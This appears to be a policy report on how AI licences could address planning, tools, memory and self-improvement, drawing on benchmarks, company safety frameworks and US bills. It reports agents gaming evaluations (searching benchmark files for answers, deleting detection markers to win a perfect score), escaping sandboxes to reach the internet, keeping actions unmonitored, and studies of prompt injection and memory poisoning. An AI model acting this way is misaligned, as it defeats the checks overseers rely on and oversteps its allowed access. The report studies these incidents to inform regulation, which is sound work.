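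A model that can run code can also make its own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run programs in a closed-off environment. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to navigate, then others to handle combat and predict where the patrols would move. An inspector reading the harness's tool list would have found code execution but none of these programs.

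Limits on a tool can matter as much as its type. A payment tool that can send only £50 a month to one merchant is less worrying than a search tool on a computer full of medical records. A grade should therefore apply to the tool and its limits, such as the largest payment and the permitted recipients. For payments, a regulator could ask how much money the system could send before a person would notice. The joinery's owner could work that out from the bank's settings, and an inspector could check her answer without running the model.

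### OpenAI's pause on tool use

In 2026, OpenAI twice used tool access to decide which of its own work to stop. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It later restored code execution through a more limited route and assessed each job before letting it resume.

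OpenAI also requires closer monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. When an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring requirement adds an estimated 20% to the computation that OpenAI monitors.

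The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in a training run had to use a stored copy of the web to identify a person from clues in a blog post. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so it wrote code to query other search engines, but this failed at first. It then guessed that the question came from a known benchmark and searched the benchmark's files for the answer. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, a gap in the network filtering also let it reach the live internet, where it used a public chatbot.

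OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The pause ended after 11 days, on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 23 October and said it had barred internet access. At the time of the pause, the company said it would not resume training the model involved.

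The wording "defined broadly" was good enough for a company instructing its own staff, because they could ask what it meant, but a licence holder would want to know whether a calculator counted. The restriction that replaced the pause is much closer to a usable licence condition, because it specifies an effect, reaching the internet, that an inspector can test for.

Such a condition is harder to meet than to write. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had also found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw affecting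 its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The pause was also voluntary. OpenAI decided which tools counted, when it had done enough testing and when to start again. Under a licence, the regulator would have decided at least when OpenAI could start again.

### Four kinds of memory

An AI system can keep information in its context window, in saved notes, in its weights or in a searched store, a database from which the harness retrieves whatever seems relevant to the current job. The joinery's store might hold five years of invoices, far more than the model could read each morning.

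| Kind of memory | Example at the joinery | Does it survive the session? | Could an inspector read it? | Could someone erase it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | This morning's emails | No, unless the harness saves it | Yes, if the harness logs everything | Yes, by ending the session |
| Saved notes | A warning that the timber merchant charges twice | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with any backups |
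| Searched store | Five years of invoices | Yes | Yes, but there may be too much to read | Yes, record by record |
| Updated weights | A model trained further on the firm's ledger | Yes | No, only test for it by asking questions | Not one fact at a time with any confidence |

Of the four, weights are the hardest for an inspector to deal with, because nobody can open a trained network and find the line about the timber merchant. Researchers have methods for removing particular knowledge from a model, but it is hard to confirm that the knowledge has gone. The safest remedy is to go back to a copy of the weights from before the extra training, if the company kept one. Changing the weights may also change what the model can do, which brings it close to self-improvement.

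The line between the context window and saved notes is less clear than it appears in the table. When a conversation grows too long, some harnesses replace it with a summary and carry on. This technique, called compaction, could let the joinery agent spend all of October in a single session. A law that defined long-term memory as information kept across separate sessions might then not cover the agent, even though it could still use a warning from the 3rd on the 24th. The definition should therefore depend on how long the system can keep using information, regardless of how its maker divides that time into sessions.

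### Testing what a system remembers

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the few tests that score long-term memory separately. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching a well-educated adult, and adapts tests from human psychology to measure ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. One of the ten is long-term memory storage, which is separate from working memory, or what a system can hold in active attention.

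Storage has three parts. Associative memory (4%) includes applying a user's preferences without a reminder and carrying out a procedure learned earlier in the week. Meaningful memory (3%) covers the gist of stories, films and events. Verbatim memory (3%) covers items such as an address or a shopping list. The sample questions all depend on something that happened earlier. For example, the system must name a person it met the day before.

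GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0% on storage, even though GPT-5's total was 57%. Retrieving knowledge that a model already has is a separate ability, on which both models scored 4% out of a possible 10%. They earned all of that for producing ideas and words fluently, and none for avoiding invented facts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reuses the same storage scores in a formula that penalises uneven ability, so its zeros are not a second measurement.

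Products built on models that score zero for storage can still remember things. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that many current models rely on very large context windows or outside retrieval "to fake persistence". The joinery agent does much the same with its notes. The difference between real and fake memory may matter a great deal for a theory of intelligence, but it matters very little for a licence, because an agent can use a stolen password just as well from a text file as from its weights. A regulator should therefore test the whole system, including its notes and stores.

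The test would also need to be more rigorous before a duty could depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a large collection of tasks that people can assess by hand, rather than a fixed set of questions scored automatically, so two laboratories might get different results. Reynolds also objects that each system takes the test only once. This is a particular weakness when testing memory, since a system might remember a fact the next day but lose it within a month.

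A stricter version would be fairly easy to run. A tester could give the system 200 invented facts, restart it, and ask about them after a day, a week and a month. If it recalled 90% of them, and the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. That is much more precise than time-horizon estimates, which are uncertain by a factor of two. The tester could then delete the notes and stores and ask again. Any facts the system still recalled would be stored somewhere the company hadn't disclosed, possibly in the weights.

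But a precise score would not show which systems were dangerous. Almost any product with a notes folder would score highly, including the joinery's. A licence condition would also have to depend on other criteria, such as whether the memory could hold passwords, whether many agents shared it, or whether anyone could erase it. An inspector can check each of these by examining the system, but this is difficult when agents improvise a memory for themselves, as they did in the Hugging Face incident.

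### One model, two harnesses

The storage scores stop at GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. ARC-AGI-3 gives more recent evidence, but only about memory within a single game, not over days or weeks. Its score compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need.

In September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing context. For Astra, these features keep the model's private reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

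The two headline figures come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but that explains very little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that even with reasoning set to "none", the model scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

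OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

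The harness accounts for only part of the improvement. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, and much of that increase presumably came from a better model. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals, so a better harness might make less difference to the joinery's accounts.

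Even so, the gap is a serious problem for a licence granted to the model alone. Suppose a law imposed extra duties at a score of 80%. With the same weights, Astra would avoid those duties if the regulator tested it on the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7%, but not on the Provider Adapter, where it scored 99.9%. Customers would have no reason to choose the weaker setup, because the Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

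A regulator could deal with part of this by testing each model in the best harness its developer offers, but it couldn't test every harness that customers might build later. A harness can also make a system safer. OpenAI found that the one in its public ChatGPT service sharply reduced attacks on infrastructure. The licence would therefore have to name the harness, tools and memory tested with the model, because the results might not apply to a different combination.

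An inspector may not be able to read a system's memory even if it has been named. ARC Prize can see the notes in the Standard harness but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, which contributed to the higher score. An inspector in the same position would know that the system had a better memory but not what was in it.

### When a customer adds the tool

The FRONTIER Act, the pending bill that would have developers choose their own capability thresholds, covers changes to a model after release. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that requires a catastrophic risk assessment. Its examples are enabling a new kind of fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights and adding a new feature. Developers would have to publish a report before or when they deploy a model with such a modification.

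The definition is somewhat circular, since a developer may not know whether a change needs a risk assessment until it has assessed the risk. The Under Secretary for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria, and large developers would have to explain in their own frameworks how they decide which changes need an assessment. A notes folder for one joinery business would presumably not count, while a memory shared by millions of agents might.

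Suppose the bill is law and the joinery's software supplier has 100,000 client firms. The supplier pays a developer for access to a frontier model. In March it adds a database of every client's accounts and a tool that makes payments from them. The agents have instructions to keep clients out of overdraft, and in June they start paying struggling firms' bills with other firms' money. By the time anyone notices, they have taken an average of £10,000 from each client, or £1 billion in total.

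That would be a catastrophe under the bill, because the loss is over $1 billion and the transfers would be theft if a person had made them. The bill excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but that exclusion probably wouldn't apply here because the model chose the transfers.

Yet probably nobody would have breached the substantial-modification clause. The duty to publish a report falls on the "frontier developer", a company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. The supplier has not trained one, and the developer has not changed what it offers. The bill's definition of "deploy" already includes making a model available for combination with other software, so the supplier was using the model in a way the original release allowed. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that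 companies that only use other firms' AI tools would face the lightest requirements.

The developer might still have breached a different duty. A large developer has to follow its published framework, so it would be at fault if it had promised there to review customers that handle payments and had not reviewed this one. The supplier might also face ordinary claims from its clients.

The result changes if the developer itself adds the database and payment tool and offers them to every customer. A new feature that could move this much money would very likely need a fresh risk assessment. Releasing it without a report would breach the bill, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each day the breach continued. For the largest developers, the Under Secretary could also order an extra outside assessment after a substantial modification to their "model, system, or operations".

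It is less clear whether the supplier would count as training a frontier model if it downloaded a model's published weights and trained them further on its clients' ledgers. A lawyer could argue that it would, since fine-tuning counts towards a model's total compute. The better reading is probably that it wouldn't, because its own training would use a tiny fraction of the bill's compute threshold.

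A licence held only by the developer would have the same gap if it copied this clause. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a non-binding report, recommends an approach that could close this gap: responsibility should reflect each party's actual control over models, interfaces, permissions and applications. The supplier would then be responsible for the payment tool and the shared database, and the developer for the model and any features that came with it.

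The developer could sometimes help to enforce the supplier's duty. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, the supplier's software normally has to send it a name and description of each tool, so the developer could notice a payment tool and ask about it. If the developer has published the weights and the supplier runs the model, the developer can't see the tools. A rule for suppliers would therefore have to work without the developer's help. It would also need a lower limit, so that a joinery with one bank account didn't need a licence to pay its timber merchant. For payment tools, that limit could be the total amount of money the system can move.

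## Can self-improvement be defined and measured?

In self-improvement, an AI system changes itself or does some of the work that makes its successor better. By contrast, a customer adds a tool or a memory to a finished model from outside. Self-improvement can produce anything from a new line in a notes file to a new generation of models, and "self-improving" fairly describes nearly all of these changes.

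### Five steps, from better notes to a successor

The smallest step in self-improvement is saving better notes. In *Reflexion* (2023), Noah Shinn and colleagues had a language model write a short comment on each failed attempt and read it before trying again. GPT-4 solved 91% of a set of small programming problems with this method and 80% without it. The method changed only the text available to the model. The joinery agent's warning about the timber merchant is the same kind of improvement.

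A system can also rewrite its own harness. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025. It starts with a simple coding agent. In each round, the program picks an agent from a growing archive, shows it a record of its failures and has it edit its own code. The new version attempts some coding tasks and joins the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in one benchmark, up from 20%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from changes to the agent's code, such as better file-editing tools and a routine for producing several solutions and choosing between them.

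The third step is a system that updates its weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write its own training material about it and train on that material. The model later answered 47% of questions about such passages correctly without seeing the passages again, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But repeated updates made it forget earlier passages, so a system that changes its weights doesn't necessarily improve overall.

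The next case is a system that does part of its developer's AI research. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a 2025 coding agent that runs on the company's Gemini models, found a faster way to do one of the calculations in Gemini's training, which cut the training time by about 1%.

The last step is a system that builds its successor without help or direction. It would have to design the model, collect the data, run the training and fix whatever went wrong. No developer has reported having such a system.

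### What the word "self-improving" would cover

A statute that applied to any "self-improving" system without defining the term would clearly cover the first three steps. Whether it would cover the fourth is arguable, because AlphaEvolve made a later model cheaper to train but did not change itself, and people chose the problem and decided whether to use the answer.

A lawyer could make part of the same argument about the fifth step, where a system builds a separate successor. The system leaves its own weights alone, so in the narrowest sense it hasn't improved itself. A court would probably reject that reading, because legislators worry most about successors. Still, the term "self-improvement" would apply more clearly to the joinery's notes than to building a successor, which is the most dangerous case.

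Adding "recursive" to the definition of self-improvement helps less than one might expect. The Darwin Gödel Machine is recursive, since its improved agents make the later improvements, but it is a research prototype built on an ordinary model that never changes.

Drafters would do better to name the thing that changes. An inspector can compare a harness's code, or a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, with the version that the regulator approved. That comparison shows with near certainty whether anything has changed, but not whether the system has become more capable. To measure that, testers would also have to run both versions on the same tasks.

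Those tasks should be ones the system hasn't been trying to improve at. Zhang and colleagues set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce agents' false claims to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect those claims, so a regulator relying on the same score would have recorded an improvement.

### When one improvement leads to another

Lorica's distinction between a bounded improvement and one that improves the process itself can be expressed as a number. Suppose a system's first change to itself adds 10 points to its score on a test, and each later change adds k times as much as the one before. If k is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and their total can never exceed 10 / (1 − 0.8), or 50 points. If k is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and they keep growing until something else limits them.

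A legislator who fears runaway improvement wants to know whether k, the ratio of each round's gain to the previous round's, is above 1. If the first gain was 10 points, an inspector who has seen two rounds has to distinguish a second gain of 8 points (k = 0.8) from one of 12 (k = 1.2). On a test of 200 tasks, with a score near 50%, the standard error of each gain is about 5 points, so the inspector can't tell them apart. More rounds would help, but a system with a k of 1.2 would keep improving during those rounds, and a test with a maximum score can't show acceleration once the system gets close to that maximum.

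The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a better kind of evidence. Zhang and colleagues ran a second version in which the original agent always proposed the changes, so any gain in later agents' ability to propose changes had no effect. That version improved less. A licence could require a comparison like this for a system that edits its own harness. It would be much harder to require one for a developer's whole research programme, because no company would run a second programme with last year's models only to measure the difference in speed.

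### Where three companies draw the line

The leading developers have each written a threshold for AI research into their voluntary safety policies. These thresholds are the most detailed attempts so far to define when self-improvement becomes dangerous.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two tests, and meeting either is enough. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is met if the pace of AI progress has doubled or will double, plausibly in large part because of automated research. This pace is compared with both the expected rate and the fastest rate the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also look likely to bring further acceleration.

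OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in August 2026, has a lower threshold, High, and an upper one, Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI defines as fully automated AI research. The two signs of this would be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" and a new generation of model developed in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's example of the second is a jump like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks, with that pace kept up for several months.

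Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for machine learning research. The February 2025 version had two. A model reached one if it substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the other if it could, at roughly comparable cost, do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI.

| Company and threshold | Key wording | Number | What follows |
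|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers", or "dramatic acceleration" | Cost within a factor of 5, or double the rate of progress | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review |
| OpenAI, High | "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" for every researcher | None | Stronger security controls |
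| OpenAI, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or much faster model generations | One-fifth of the 2024 time | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration, or automation of any team's work (February 2025 version) | None in that version | Mitigations, with a safety case, before release or high-risk internal use; security for the weights |

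The consequences differ more than the thresholds do. OpenAI's upper threshold is the only one in the table that would stop development. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards for release and for high-risk internal use, but not for further development, so it could continue training a model that had reached the threshold if the model's weights were secure enough. One way to show this is to match the security that other companies apply to similar models, so weak security elsewhere could lower the standard.

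Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to meeting unilaterally. It recommends that a developer at this threshold make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It suggests that third parties should eventually judge such arguments, possibly under national regulation, which would be much closer to a licence.

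### Numbers that are hard to apply

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, whether in numbers or in words.

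The scores depend on the researchers' judgement, and a company scores for having a commitment, whether or not it is a good one. They also predate the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies. But the complaint about wording still applies to much of the table, where terms such as "superhuman" and "mid-career" have no agreed tests. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes the same objection to OpenAI's upper threshold, and adds that OpenAI has never defined which safeguards would meet its Critical standard. It also notes that self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator in the published GPT-5.5 safety report.

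Even a threshold with a number can be hard to use. OpenAI's one-fifth threshold is met only if the pace lasts for several months. At four weeks a generation, the company would have produced about three new generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this its lagging indicator. Its leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, has no numerical threshold.

The companies have also had to decide what to do when they aren't sure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an older threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked, so it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy.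 The current threshold is much higher because it concerns the entire research staff rather than a junior member.

OpenAI was in a similar position in August, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. Anthropic, by contrast, announced that a model had not crossed a threshold, although it was losing confidence in such judgements. A licence condition would have to specify which of these situations triggers the duty. If the developer must show that its model is below the threshold, the duty will begin early when there is doubt. But the duty may never begin if the regulator must show that the model is above the threshold, because most of the evidence is inside the company.

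Google DeepMind says it may judge a model's ability to do AI research partly by how much the company's own work has sped up. In other fields, such as cyberattacks, its testers have to allow for outsiders who might try harder than they do to bring out a model's abilities, but for AI research it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google. This approach is sensible, and possibly better than any benchmark, but a regulator would need access to the company's internal records to check the results. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the current version of the company's framework, describes that version as an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

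Vague wording in these policies can already have legal consequences, even though the policies aren't licences. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

### What companies reported in 2026

Anthropic has published more figures on the automation of its own research than most developers have. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, it reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's working software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

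That is a striking change in how the company works, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the research goes. Suppose writing code used to take 30% of a researcher's time, and AI now does 80% of it instantly. The researcher saves 24% of the working week and can do about 1.3 times as much work. Even if AI did all the coding, the figure would only rise to about 1.4, unless AI also sped up choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Measuring the share of code written by AI also weights a trivial script and an important new training method only by their length.

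Anthropic's second measure, published in September, is closer to what a regulator would want to know. The company estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. If the models wrongly credited Claude with 10% of the work that people had led, a true share of 18% would appear as 26%. But the same error would have made the reported share at least 10% in February, when it was under 1%, so a constant bias can't explain the rise. The bias could have grown if newer models write more confident accounts of their work and the rating model treats that confidence as evidence that Claude led it. An outside body could check this by having people rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings.

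Anthropic gives a reason for such a check in its own policy. It warns that by the time AI has automated research, AI systems may be doing much of the analysis that companies use to assess risk, so developers should consider carefully whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic also reported finding no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. This third result comes closest to the company's formal threshold and suggests that it had not met the second of its two tests.

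OpenAI's main claim uses a different unit. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that a person had needed to step in on more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October figures in *Research acceleration* support this. A system that needs help with most jobs of half a day or more can still be very useful, especially if the company can run thousands of copies. But it is unclear how the intern compares with the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold, because the company defines the intern by the length of its tasks and the engineer by its effect on researchers.

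None of these figures comes from an experiment that compares research with and without AI. METR ran one on ordinary software work in 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, and today's would very likely do better. The result is still a reason to be careful with companies' estimates of their own speed, and the method would work for many research tasks. A regulator could require a developer to run such a trial on a sample of its work, though researchers who now depend on AI might object to working without it.

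### How a company can pass one measure and fail another

By August 2026, Anthropic's models were writing most of its code and leading a quarter of its research, but the company had seen no sustained doubling of progress. These findings are compatible. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led had taken people no time, and everything else had taken as long as before, the same staff would have done about 1.35 times as much work. That is a large gain for a company, but well short of a doubling.

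More work doesn't translate directly into more progress, either. Anthropic explains its threshold with an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so "effective" scale grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' growth in one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

Now suppose AI doubles the pace of work on algorithms and does nothing for the supply of chips. Algorithms improve ninefold in a year and compute still triples, for a total of 27 times. In these terms the rate of progress is

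ln 27 / ln 9 = 1.5

times the old rate. A company that had doubled the pace of its algorithmic research would therefore still be below Anthropic's line. To reach 81 times with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which is three times the old pace.

OpenAI's upper threshold is further off than Anthropic's. If each model generation requires the same increase in effective scale, producing one in a fifth of the time means making five years' progress in one year, which is a 9^5-fold increase, or about 59,000-fold. With compute still tripling, algorithms would have to advance at nine times the old pace. A company could go well past Anthropic's threshold and remain far below OpenAI's, even if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed about the facts.

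The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic said readers could have taken this to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, so in April it clarified that it meant progress in overall AI capabilities. On the figures in the example, a company might be above the threshold if it is measured by researcher productivity and below it if it is measured by overall capabilities. If a licence had depended on the February wording, the company's lawyers would have argued that it meant overall capabilities.

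A company can also seem to pass the threshold when AI has contributed nothing. If its compute grew 27-fold in a year and its algorithms improved threefold as usual, progress would double because it had bought more chips. Anthropic's rule excludes growth that comes from compute or extra staff. But in a real year a company buys chips, hires people and automates research all at once, so someone has to decide how much each contributed. Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and Anthropic itself judges what is plausible. This threshold is easier to trigger than one that requires proof.

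### The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act

There is no agreed measure of self-improvement, and Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, have proposed that the government start by collecting data. Their bill was introduced on 27 August 2026 and then went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, according to OurCongress' *H.R. 10180* (2026). The pending bill would not create a licence.

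The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) applies to the voluntary agreements under which developers let the government test models before release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, makes these agreements through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The bill would bar NIST's director from signing one with a frontier developer unless the agreement met two conditions.

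One condition is that the developer would have to disclose, if the director asked, how far it had used AI to research or develop the model under test. The director could request any measure of this use that the developer kept in the ordinary course of business. The director could also request an estimate of how much of the use had gone on without human review, and an explanation of how the developer made the estimate. The other condition is that the government's evaluation must test whether the model can do AI research by itself. NIST would also use this information to follow trends across the industry.

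Anthropic's figure for the research that Claude leads would be an obvious request for the director. The estimate of work done without human review might be even more useful, because it is close to what worries people about the fifth step and, unlike a rate of progress, describes events that leave records. But the bill doesn't define "human review". One developer might count a glance at a summary while another counts only a line-by-line check, so their percentages would not be comparable. The required explanation of the method should at least reveal the difference.

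The bill sets no threshold, and no duty follows if a developer reports that AI did nearly all the work. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, the sponsors argue that the government has no reliable way to track how fast these capabilities are growing inside companies, or to notice a sudden leap. They present the bill as a response to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which would require measuring how fast it is moving.

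This order also makes practical sense because a restriction written today would have to adopt one company's definition or invent a new one, and the arithmetic above shows how much would depend on that choice. A few years of comparable figures would show which measures rise before capabilities do and which only reflect changes in programmers' working habits.

The drawback is that the bill would do little to make an unwilling developer take part. According to MeriTalk, Harrigan's office has emphasised that participation in the evaluations would remain voluntary and that the bill creates no new mandates for companies. A developer that disliked the questions could refuse to sign an agreement, and the government would then learn less about its models than it does now. The restriction also applies to entering into agreements, so it would probably not affect existing ones.

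The bill covers internal models only partly, because its test of research ability would apply only to models that the government was evaluating before deployment. If an internal model had helped to build a model that the developer submitted, the director would learn through the disclosure condition how much work the internal model had done, but not necessarily how capable it was.

A licensing law could require developers to answer the same questions. Any developer training a frontier model would have to report how much of the research AI had done without review, and keep the records behind the figure. Nobody would have to decide what counts as "self-improving", and an error of a few percentage points would do little harm. Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties than those it now attaches to full automation. The share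 of unreviewed work is a reasonable candidate for such a threshold, once regulators have defined review and tracked the figure at more than one company.

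## What could a licensee be required to do?

A licensee could be required to report how much research AI did without human review, which would not restrict the system. Most other duties would limit what the system can do or what its operator can change, so they are more burdensome and need better evidence to justify them.

| Capability | Possible duty | Purpose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Stop after a set number of hours or actions | Catch a bad decision before others build on it | Slower work |
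| Planning | Get a person's approval at set points | Prevent harm that nobody can undo | Staff time |
| Tools | Use only the tools on a list | Limit what the system can affect | An application for each new tool |
| Tools | Give each agent only the access its job needs | Limit the damage if it misbehaves | Separate accounts and keys to manage |
| Tools | Log every action | Find out what happened, and stop it sooner | Monitoring, and less privacy for customers |
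| Memory | Let inspectors read the notes | Find passwords and planted instructions | Less privacy for customers |
| Memory | Delete notes after a set time, or on request | Stop old mistakes from lasting | Useful lessons lost |
| Self-improvement | Notify the regulator of each change | Keep the licence matched to the system | Paperwork |
| Self-improvement | Test the changed system, and wait for approval | Keep an untested system from running | Delay and computing |

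A limit on run length does little if the next run can continue the same work. Even if OpenAI had stopped every agent in the Hugging Face incident after 12 hours, a successor could have read the stopped agent's notes and carried on. The limit should therefore apply to the whole job, and a job that reaches it should stay on hold until someone has reviewed it.

Approval points can become a formality, a problem hospitals have had for decades. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety warnings in prescribing software. Many of those warnings were trivial, so overriding them was often the right decision. A licence should probably require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. If an agent takes 60 outside actions in a run, four of them irreversible, and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing only those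 four would take 20 minutes instead of the five hours needed to review them all.

The evidence for limiting an agent's tools is better. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues hid hostile instructions in text that an agent would read while working. They then tried a defence in which the agent first chose the tools its task needed and lost access to the rest. This cut the share of attacks that succeeded from more than half to under a tenth. The defence can't help when the attack needs the same tools as the task, so an agent that has to send payments remains exposed to a fake invoice. A pending bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, would let federal agencies limit each agent to the access its job requires, watch what it does and shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

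Logs are most useful after something has gone wrong, as the agents' transcripts were for METR. The monitoring gap at OpenAI suggests that a licence should also require the operator to keep the log where the agent can't alter or bypass it.

Memory needs inspection because a few bad entries can do a lot of damage. In *AgentPoison* (2024), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues planted malicious records in the stores that several agents searched. The attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, although the planted records made up less than 0.1% of the store. A rule that notes be deleted after 90 days would limit how long such a record could do harm, but a single run might be enough to cause the harm. The rule would also delete useful notes, such as the joinery agent's warning about the timber merchant, unless someone renewed them. An erasure duty needs an exception for evidence, or an operator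 could lawfully destroy the records of an accident.

A licensee could be required to retest a system after it improves itself, because further training can easily undo a model's safeguards. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that even training on harmless data could weaken those safeguards, as Toh and Jain (2026) note in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. So an operator can't assume that a routine update is safe just because its purpose is harmless.

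However, requiring official approval for every update would be very slow. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on 10 November, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release and again after substantial modifications. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, each review could take 30 days and could be extended by another 30. If every update to a system updated weekly needed such a review, four more versions would be ready before the first 30-day review ended.

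### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates medical software that changes after approval. A manufacturer that significantly changes an approved product normally has to apply again. Since 2022, however, federal law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the product, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. The law also requires the product to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't win approval for a poor product by promising to improve it.

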